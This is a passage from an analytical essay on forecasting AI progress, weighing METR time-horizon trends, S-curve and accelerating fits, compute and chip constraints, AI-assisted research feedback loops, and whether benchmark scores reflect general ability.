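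Both estimates are very rough, and measurement error inflates the noise in each. The second also makes progress look too steady, because it leaves out the slow period before 2024, a choice made in hindsight. It assumes that the slope changed abruptly that year, so a forecast that relies on its low noise should allow for another change.

The faster pace has continued, as Becker expected it would if the change was real, so luck has become a less likely explanation. The acceleration also appears on both of METR's sets of tasks, in the ECI and in the mathematics index. Most likely, growth has persisted since 2019 but its rate has changed at least once. The size of the change is much less certain, because these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training.

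### Has it changed again?

METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. This would be a second change of pace if it holds for AI in general, but that is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than those of other companies.

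Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while without making the best available models improve any faster.

The result also depends on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these models rule out the view that there was a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, though he writes that someone looking only at public models could argue for it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 because it includes the unreleased models.

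METR has other reservations. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Outsiders can't examine most of the supporting evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative.

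For a forecast of general AI, the rate for all developers is more relevant than the rate for one company. If a 1.4-fold speed-up on the index carried over fully to time horizons, the seven doublings in the worked example would take 1.7 years instead of 2.3. With a 1.1-fold speed-up, they would take 2.1 years.

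## Can the data tell steady growth from slowing or accelerating growth?

Every doubling time so far has come from fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but other curves can fit the same points equally well. If progress follows an S-curve, it will slow and may stop short of general AI. If it is superexponential, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the crossing date is earlier than a straight-line fit would give.

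### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

*Logistic equation and COVID-19* (2020) gives the standard equation for an S-curve:

dN/dt = rN × (1 − N/C)

N is the growing quantity, C is its ceiling and r is its initial growth rate. While N is far below C, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is almost the same as dN/dt = rN, which describes exponential growth. The quantity grows at 99% of its initial rate when it is at 1% of the ceiling, and at half its initial rate when it is at half the ceiling. Gains on an ordinary scale get larger until this halfway point, called the inflection point, and smaller afterwards.

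An exponential that matches the S-curve early on later exceeds it by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − N/C), where N is the S-curve's current value and C is its ceiling. At the inflection point, where N is half of C, that factor is two, or one doubling. METR's estimates can easily be wrong by that much.

The table shows that early measurements do little to distinguish an S-curve from an exponential. In this example, a measure follows an S-curve exactly and doubles every four months at first. A forecaster has ten measurements, taken four months apart, each with a standard error of half a doubling. The likelihood ratio in the last column is how many times more probable the data are under the true S-curve than under the best-fitting exponential.

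| Latest measurement | Share of ceiling | Growth rate, relative to initial rate | Doublings below the initial exponential | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months before inflection | 10% | 90% | 0.15 | 1.02 |
| At inflection | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 months after | 67% | 33% | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 8 months after | 80% | 20% | 2.3 | 11 |
| 12 months after | 89% | 11% | 3.2 | 34 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the data should not change anyone's mind. Someone who began by giving the S-curve a 20% chance would still give it about 20% thirteen months before the inflection point, despite having three years of data. Even at the inflection point, the ratio is below 2 because the fitted exponential flattens slightly to match the slowdown, and the evidence becomes strong only when growth has nearly stopped.

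More accurate measurements would help to recognise a bend in the trend as it happens, but not to predict it. With a standard error of a tenth of a doubling, the data would be enough to tell a bend from steady growth at the inflection point. Thirteen months earlier, the ratio would still be only about 1.5.

Steady growth so far is evidence against S-curves that would have flattened by now, but it is only very weak evidence against those whose inflection point is still a year or more away.

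### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemiologists have an easier version of this problem, because they understand what drives an epidemic and often have daily counts. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that even this was not enough to predict an epidemic's peak.

Researchers added a group of people confined at home to a standard epidemic model and fitted it to the daily number of active COVID-19 cases in Spain up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown. The model matched the data well, but its 95% range included both cases levelling off and cases continuing to grow exponentially at a slower rate. It gave only a 26% chance that the confinement measures would make cases peak. Cases did peak around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the forecast applied to weaker measures than those in force at the peak.

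Growth had already slowed by the end of March, but this did not show whether the outbreak would end, because confinement slows growth even when it is not strict enough to end the outbreak. With the median values that Castro and colleagues fitted for Spain, cases double every 1.7 days before the lockdown and eventually every 31 days after it. They continue to grow exponentially until the disease starts to run out of people to infect. Someone watching the growth slow could easily mistake this for the top of an S-curve.

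Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with artificial data that contained no errors. The range of predictions was still wide, because tiny differences in the fitted values grow exponentially. The data were useful for predicting whether confinement would end the outbreak, since the model assigned only a 3% probability to the wrong answer, but they were not enough to predict the number of cases precisely. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

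The difficulty isn't specific to their model. In *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem simulated a plain S-curve 10,000 times with very small random errors, estimated the inflection point each time, and found that a good fit to the data so far doesn't imply an accurate forecast. The forecast also depends on which kind of S-curve is used. In all nine cases examined in *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data* (2020), three of them for Shanghai, the standard S-curve underestimated the final number of infections, while a variant called the Gompertz curve overestimated it.

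AI forecasters have much less data, with a few dozen models instead of daily counts, and they don't know the ceiling or understand the mechanism in any detail. But their forecasts may be less sensitive to small errors. That sensitivity is greatest near the threshold between growth and decline. Spain was close to that threshold, and there is no particular reason to think that AI progress is close to a similar one.

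### The Wharton S-curve

The Wharton team that Alexander criticised fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*). They found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. METR had also tried an S-curve in its original study, but had reported an inflection point far in the future.

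The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, these correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

The S-curve's apparent clear win depends on measuring errors in minutes instead of logarithms. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes. A curve that puts it at 8 minutes is wrong by a factor of two, but its squared error is only 16. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, according to *The Autonomous Frontier*. A curve that misses this by only 20% has a squared error of about 750. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few models.

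A curve fitted this way can be badly wrong about early models while adding almost nothing to the total error. For example, suppose an S-curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025 and passes through METR's first estimates for o3 (1 hour 30 minutes) and GPT-5. Its ceiling is about 3.7 hours. Extended back to 2019, it gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second, which is over a thousand times too short. Since GPT-2's actual horizon was at most a few seconds, the error is negligible when measured in minutes.

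METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Castro and colleagues did the same with their epidemic curves because a linear scale would have given too much weight to the latest days. Giving recent models extra weight is defensible when the question is whether progress is slowing now. But a single exponential fitted to the whole record will also tend to fit recent models poorly if progress has accelerated. Some of METR's larger error may therefore reflect the faster pace since 2024 rather than a slowdown.

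Later models soon exceeded the curve. On METR's larger set of tasks, where o3 and GPT-5 have longer horizons, the same method gives a ceiling of about 5.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month the paper appeared, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. That alone was not conclusive, because METR's interval started at 5 hours, below the ceiling. But if GPT-6 Astra can do tasks of about 40 hours, as reported in November, its horizon is more than seven times the ceiling.

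This rules out an S-curve that levels off at a few hours, but not one that levels off at a thousand hours. Today's models would be at only a few per cent of that higher ceiling, and the curve up to that point would look almost exactly exponential.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which progress comes from two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

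Here "base" is the ability of the underlying language model, and "reasoning" is what that model gains from training to work through a problem in steps. Each follows an S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants fitted to the data. The reasoning term is zero for models without this training. The formula multiplies the two because reasoning training needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful.

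In this account, progress came from larger models and more data until they became too expensive, and then from reasoning. The fitted inflection point for base ability was 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The inflection point for reasoning was 6 June 2026, a year later than the single S-curve's.

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler version, which multiplies several identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of the product is the sum of the curves' growth rates. With three S-curves, the product at first grows three times as fast as any one of them. Its growth slows to roughly twice the rate of a single curve after the first inflection point and to the rate of a single curve after the second, and it levels off after the third. A series of technologies that each level off can therefore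 produce a long period of rapid growth.

But the growth rate in the theorem can only fall, while METR's trend line became steeper in 2024. The fitted model can accelerate because it adds its reasoning term to 1. The sum stays near 1 while reasoning contributes little, then starts to grow when reasoning improves.

The paper compares several versions of this model by their squared errors. The version with two S-curves had an error of 204. When Ge and colleagues replaced both S-curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875, which they took as evidence that S-curve growth is more plausible within their model. This evidence is weak, partly because the curves were fitted in different ways. METR's single exponential is nearly a special case of the version with two exponentials, so that version should do at least as well if it is fitted to minimise the same error. Instead, its error is eight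 times as large as METR's, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the AI models' passes and failures on individual tasks. They acknowledge that the different fitting methods make such comparisons unfair. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

Their model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, then levelled off, so results from AI models released in the first half of 2026 could not be used to tell which was right. Both forecasts turned out too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's first estimate gives a time horizon of about 7 hours in July 2026, or 10 to 11 hours on the larger set of tasks. Opus 4.6 had passed that level in February, and the figure reported for Astra, released in September, is nearly two doublings above it.

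Ge and colleagues say they aimed "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to provide a rigorous forecast of their own. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, but their conclusion presents the alternative view as one in which growth "is not exponential", which is more than their evidence can support. They argue more convincingly that whether progress levels off depends on whether researchers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They say that answering this requires knowledge of the field, and they leave the question open.

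### Four curves that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared four shapes with a single method. Moss estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, allowing for the fact that some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length. He then assumed that ability follows one of four curves over time:

- a straight line, which means a constant doubling time
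- a quadratic curve, which keeps accelerating
- a power-law curve, which can accelerate or slow down
- a saturating curve, which is an S-curve with a ceiling.

All four curves fitted METR's newer data about equally well. Moss compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores were too close to favour any of them. But the curves gave very different forecasts. The table shows when each reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and one of 125 years. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with fully automated programming.

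| Curve | One month: average date | One month: 95% range | 125 years: average date | 125 years: 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | July 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | June 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

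The straight line doubles every 4.3 months. Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.5 doublings, or just under four years at that rate. The quadratic curve makes the same increase in about two years, doubling every 2.4 months on average. The two curves' average dates are 10 months apart at the one-month threshold and 31 months apart at 125 years.

Each range is calculated as if its curve were known to be right. A forecaster who is unsure which curve is right has to combine the ranges, which gives a range from mid-2028 to late 2033 and some chance that the crossing never happens. That chance depends almost entirely on how plausible the forecaster thought a ceiling was before seeing the data.

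Even the separate ranges are too narrow. Moss warns that he treated the human completion times as exact, although they are rough. He also fits fixed trends, and modeling progress as a random walk would make the later dates much less certain.

Moss tried a fifth curve, in which ability becomes infinite at a definite date, as population does in von Foerster's formula. The data hardly changed his initial assumption about that date, so they contained almost no information about it.

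The power-law curve was the only one of the four that could either speed up or slow down, and it accelerated when fitted to the data. Moss concludes that the data don't support slowing growth, at least in that model. But this is weak evidence that acceleration will continue. If the pace increased only once, in 2024, a smooth curve fitted across the change would show it as gradual acceleration and extend that acceleration into the future.

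### METR's reply and the refit

Thomas Kwa, a researcher on METR's original study, replied that METR's data goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. He thought the more strongly curved shapes would fit the early models badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record best.

Moss refitted the curves to all the data, but the result did not clearly support Kwa's guess. The scores of the four curves differed by at most about three points, down from six. None of the curves fit well, because the models from before mid-2024 added a visible change of slope that is hard to match with a single smooth curve. Moss thinks leaving out the older models is acceptable and probably preferable.

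The refit did not include the most obvious alternative, two straight lines that meet around 2024. Moss thought this would match METR's charts better than one line, but did not try it because each run took so long. If this model fits best, the older data are good evidence that progress accelerated once, but they don't show whether it will again.

Moss had also called METR's 80% time horizon too long by about a factor of ten. He argued that it described a task of average difficulty for its length, while a user cares about a randomly chosen task of that length, and some of those are very hard and lower the success rate. Kwa answered that METR's method is already closer to the second definition, and Moss withdrew his description of it. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The choice of definition affects the estimate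 of today's horizon more than the forecast dates. In Moss's model, switching from the first definition to the second delays the date when the horizon reaches 125 years by 20 months on the straight line and 10 months on the quadratic curve.

### What more data could settle

Future models' results will rule out curves with low ceilings, as earlier results ruled out the Wharton S-curve. They should also reveal any large change of slope, after a delay, as *METR Time Horizons* describes for the 2024 acceleration. Similarly, when AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tasks in May 2026, it said it was unclear whether the latest results represented a new, faster trend.

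Better measurements of the newest models would shorten this delay. The alternative calculations in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) mostly make the trend line flatter at its recent end, as an S-curve would. The lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6 is 1.2 doublings below the standard one, slightly more than the gap between an exponential and an S-curve at the inflection point. Until METR narrows this range, the choice of method alone could create or hide a bend of that size.

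Another problem is that nobody knows how difficulty increases for tasks longer than those already tested. Fithian and Drew Nguyen estimated each model's ability on a separate scale, then worked out how human time converts into difficulty for AI. When they rescaled the abilities to match METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

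But the conversion is known only for tasks up to about 30 hours. Horizons will rise sharply if a 300-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 30-hour one, and flatten if it is far more difficult. Either could look like a trend break even if the pace of underlying progress hasn't changed.

The choice of measure also affects the apparent shape of growth. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the reliability of METR's human testers instead of a fixed 50% success rate. On that measure, horizons have risen much more steeply, and the data support superexponential growth more strongly.

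New tasks may also fail to keep up with the models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher guesses that horizons on METR's kind of software task will exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, and suspects that METR will struggle to create tasks long enough to measure this. METR's November update added longer tasks, but if models complete those as quickly, the highest measurements will again reflect the test's limits more than AI's abilities.

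By the time the data can tell steady growth from accelerating growth, much of the growth may already have happened. Suppose one forecaster expects a doubling every four months, and another expects the first doubling to take four months and each later one to take 10% less time than the one before. Their forecasts differ by only 0.4 doublings after a year and by a full doubling after about 17 months. By then, if the second forecaster is right, AI will have completed three quarters of the seven doublings in the worked example.

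## What keeps the rate steady, and can those causes continue?

Capability scores can't show by themselves whether AI progress will stay steady, so forecasters also study what produces it. A steady trend doesn't require steady effort. For decades the density of computer chips doubled about every two years, but the doublings took more and more researchers. The industry came to need more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

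Research productivity, the progress each researcher contributes, fell by about 6.8% a year in the chip industry, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate it halves every ten years, so the number of researchers has to double every ten years to sustain Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues also found falling productivity in a wide range of other industries and products. Exponential growth continued because research effort grew fast enough to make up for the decline. If that effort only stays constant, growth slows.

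### How fast AI's inputs are growing

The inputs to AI are growing much faster than the chip industry's research staff did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects most of the estimates below. The revenue figures come from 80,000 Hours.

| Input | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training the largest models | 4 to 5 times a year | since 2010, with few data after 2024 |
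| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3 times a year | recent |
| Staff at the leading companies | 2 to 3 times a year | 2023 to 2025 |
| Revenue from the most advanced AI | 3 times, then 4.7, then 5.5 | 2024, 2025, 2026 to September |

Better algorithms add to these inputs. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance. A common estimate is that it triples every year, though some estimates are as high as tenfold. If training uses 4 times as much computing power each year and each unit goes 3 times as far, effective computing power grows 12-fold a year.

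Higher spending explains most of the growth in the computing power used to train AI. According to 80,000 Hours, this computing power grows about fourfold a year because spending rises to 2.5 times its previous level, chips become 1.3 times faster, and adapting chips to AI contributes another factor of 1.3. If spending keeps growing at that rate, the cost of a training run will rise from $10 billion to about $1 trillion in five years.

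Staff numbers can't keep growing at this pace either. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in March 2025. If it doubled its staff every year, it would have about 3 million by March 2035. The chip industry was able to double its number of researchers every decade for half a century, but AI companies are using up the available money and talent much faster.

Some of the recent pace may have come from expanding reinforcement learning, which can't grow as fast again. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning took a tiny share of training compute in 2024 and now takes most of it. While that share was rising, companies could expand reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power, but from now on the two have to grow together.

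However, companies have repeatedly found new ways to turn computing power into progress. When larger models began to give smaller gains, reasoning models kept progress going, which fits the account of progress as a series of S-curves. 80,000 Hours attributes this to researchers looking for a new approach when the old one falters, rather than to luck, and expects them to keep finding new approaches as long as computing power and research talent keep growing.

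### A model of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what would happen to METR's time horizons if computing power grew more slowly. Their model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. In the first equation, the horizon depends on effective training compute. In the second, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster.

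Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If A grows faster than this, ideas get harder to find more quickly than experiments expand, and progress slows until the two rates match. That adjustment takes only months as long as inputs grow as quickly as they have been.

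Let s be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%. If computing power for training and for experiments both grow at the rate g, then

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizons and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the ratio between those rates must have been roughly constant too. If that ratio stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

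Whitfill and colleagues estimated s at 0.454 from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. Together, these estimates mean that ten times more computing power gives a time horizon nearly eight times longer. This is close to what happened at OpenAI, where computing power and time horizon grew at almost the same rate. But Whitfill and colleagues don't consider their evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and there are signs that the gains level off in the largest models.

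They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, under which its computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. In this projection, a one-month time horizon at 50% success comes in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success comes seven years late. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the gains do level off, the delays grow, and even a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

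The model's most important assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on computing power for experiments, not on human or AI researchers. Including human researchers changes the result little. In a version of the model where OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Including AI researchers could change the result much more.

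Becker has since become more doubtful about the projected delays. He thinks some algorithmic progress may not need more computing power, and that work done by AI could more than make up for a slowdown. He also expects remarkable capabilities to arrive before any slowdown matters.

Progress since 2024 is also evidence against a strict link to computing power. Horizons began growing faster that year, and The Indian Express reports that METR is "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's later acceleration. Slower growth in computing power would probably slow progress, but by less than the model implies.

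### Money, chips and power

The largest companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres that could train a model in 2028 with 100 times the computing power used for GPT-4. This is one reason 80,000 Hours expects the current drivers of progress to last at least until then. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars. AI companies might be able to afford that if their revenue also reached trillions, which would take one to three years on current trends.

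Chips may be harder to get than money. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced manufacturing capacity for mobile phone chips, so it could make more AI chips by shifting production. AI chips now take about half of that capacity. One more doubling would use all of it, and further growth will then depend on how fast TSMC can build factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

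80,000 Hours raises the possibility that, from 2029, ASML could support growth in world chip production of only 20% a year, even at maximum output. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, the computing power available for AI would then grow by about 50% a year, whereas recently it has grown three- to fivefold a year. The estimate rests partly on remarks by the head of a chip analysis firm, and trillions of dollars in revenue would give everyone involved a strong reason to exceed it.

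Electricity is a looser limit. AI chips are on course to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a tenfold increase in that use would take 40% or more. The United States would have to build many power plants, and regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay them. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times the usual price for it.

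The slowdown's effect on the worked example depends heavily on the starting pace and the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, growing 50% a year is about 29% as fast as quadrupling each year. If the growth of horizons slowed in proportion after two more years, a four-month doubling time would become about 14 months, and a seven-month one about 24. The table compares the original threshold of 2,000 hours with one that is 12 doublings away, at about 65,000 hours, or roughly a person's working life.

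| Doubling time now | Threshold | Years to crossing, steady pace | Years to crossing, slowdown after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 doublings | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 4 months | 12 doublings | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| 7 months | 7 doublings | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| 7 months | 12 doublings | 7.0 | 19.1 |

The first row supports Becker's view that AI may reach important capabilities before a slowdown matters. The other rows show how much that conclusion depends on a fast pace and a low threshold.

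80,000 Hours expects a milder slowdown if only computing power is short, with two years' worth of progress taking three to five years. If the research workforce also stopped growing quickly, the same progress might take five to seven years, but 80,000 Hours doesn't expect that shortage until the early 2030s. It calls 2028 to 2032 the "moment of truth", when either progress slows or AI itself overcomes the limits.

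### When AI does the research

AI could overcome them by doing more of the research that improves it. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is now reported to be about that long.

At Anthropic, Claude writes 80% of the code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of the company's coding tool, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In informal polls in October, staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI.

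The speed-up in the improvement of Anthropic's models has been far smaller than 8 or 12 times. Mowshowitz recounts that the company estimated it in September at 1.5 times or more, and METR's later figure was 1.9.

Several things could explain the gap. Self-reports may be too high, and Infobae reports that METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence. More code also isn't the same as more research. Kwa (2026) calculated that eight times as much code implies more than twice the output per researcher, but only if each line is as useful as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

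Researchers are also only one input. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If each input matters in proportion to its cost, researchers who really were 12 times as productive would multiply total research effort by only 2.3, because the computing power for experiments would stay the same.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. Combined with the 1.9 estimate, this would mean AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish broadly agreed with METR but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

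A one-off increase in research effort would speed up progress only for a while, because later ideas are harder to find. Moore's law needed ever more researchers for the same reason. For the acceleration to last, AI's contribution to research has to keep growing.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI's contribution would grow fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI raises research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

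return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, so the return is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the ECI. The remaining factor must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra ECI point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

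The product is therefore about 0.6, too low for acceleration to sustain itself. But if each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, the total is 2.5 times the first improvement. Progress could therefore settle at a much faster rate while staff and computing power keep growing. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled is compatible with a loop still below the critical strength.

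The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the return to research is 2.1 and the required figure falls from 15% to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. If research effort is growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the required figure rises to about 22%. Fivefold growth is also plausible, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

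In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply only about 1.7 times. He points to the short tasks that AI handles inside OpenAI and to diminishing returns, because of which each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before. His essay appeared in September 2026, before METR's report, and its claim that there was no sign of acceleration now looks weaker.

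The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas as taking a similar view, because each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. In the same debate, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to master AI research as suddenly as it mastered mathematics, because programs can check the results in both fields.

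Even a real acceleration could be temporary. Suppose training requires two processes, and AI can reduce the computation needed for only one of them. As that process needs less, the other makes up nearly all of the total, and further gains hardly matter. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, its use of the chip can at most double.

Two researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft (METR, 2026). They list bottlenecks that could end an acceleration, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's investigators at Anthropic also saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, though they changed their minds several times and have little confidence in that finding.

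### Deliberate slowdowns

Companies and governments can also choose to slow down. AI companies paused some training in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

A one-month pause delays the rest of the trend by about a month if the old pace then resumes. Only a lasting restriction changes the slope. Noahpinion estimates that halving the pace would delay reaching a threshold from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Anthropic's results, which METR followed until late October, show no sign of such a restriction yet, but a forecast based only on chips, money and research returns leaves out the possibility of one.

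### When the causes are a better guide than the line

Knowing the causes helps most when they are easier to predict than progress itself. This is true of computing power over the next two years, because companies have already begun building the data centres. Under Lindy's rule, the four-month pace had only about an even chance of lasting another 2.3 years. Someone who finds the evidence on inputs convincing can reasonably think a slowdown in that period is less likely than the rule implies. They have less reason to expect the pace to stay exactly the same, since AI could speed it up by helping with research.

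We can be less confident that the rate will stay constant after about 2028, because spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long, even though the trend line shows no sign of a limit. Whether progress then slows depends mainly on the strength of the feedback loop, and estimates of its strength differ by a factor of three to six.

The link between inputs and progress is also uncertain. With Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5, a 12-fold yearly rise in effective compute should add about 16 points a year to the ECI, close to its recent gains of 14 or 15. But before 2024, training compute was already growing 4- to 5-fold a year while the ECI was rising by only about 8 points a year, so forecasters who relied on inputs alone would have missed the acceleration.

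A change of pace matters more when the threshold is further away. From a starting pace of one doubling every four months, horizon growth could speed up 1.4-fold, METR's figure for all developers, or slow down after two years. In either case, the date for a threshold seven doublings away stays within the 80% range that ordinary noise already gave. A threshold 12 doublings away would take 2.9 years to reach with the speed-up and 8.8 years with the slowdown.

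## Does the rising score measure general ability?

Forecasts from inputs and forecasts from the trend line both depend on premise 3, that a higher score means a system is closer to general AI. This premise can be false even if the data are sound and the trend is long and smooth, because the score may measure something narrower than general ability.

A chess program's rating can rise steadily without the program gaining general ability. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year for forty years. Anyone could forecast its rating for the next year, or when it would beat the world champion, but the program would be no closer to drafting a contract than it was at the start.

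To show that AI measures are different, forecasters need evidence that abilities outside the tests are also improving quickly enough. General AI must do nearly all the intellectual work people do, so it will arrive only when the last of the necessary abilities is good enough. A forecast based on the fastest or average rate of improvement gives a date that is too early.

### Similar slopes at different levels

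METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides the most direct evidence, applying the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Many published scores are only overall percentages, so METR often had to assume how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. It warns that any single estimate is noisy.

| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
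| Using a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | not comparable | about 20 months |

People who trust the trend emphasize the slopes, because an error in the slope changes a long forecast far more than an error in the starting level. In an example from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, halving the starting horizon delays the forecast arrival of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. On this view, a field that lags by a constant factor will still reach the same horizon, but later.

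Critics stress the levels because they show what AI can't yet do. A model with a horizon of two hours on software and two minutes on something else has no single horizon that represents its general ability. One of the main contributors to METR's original paper estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes.

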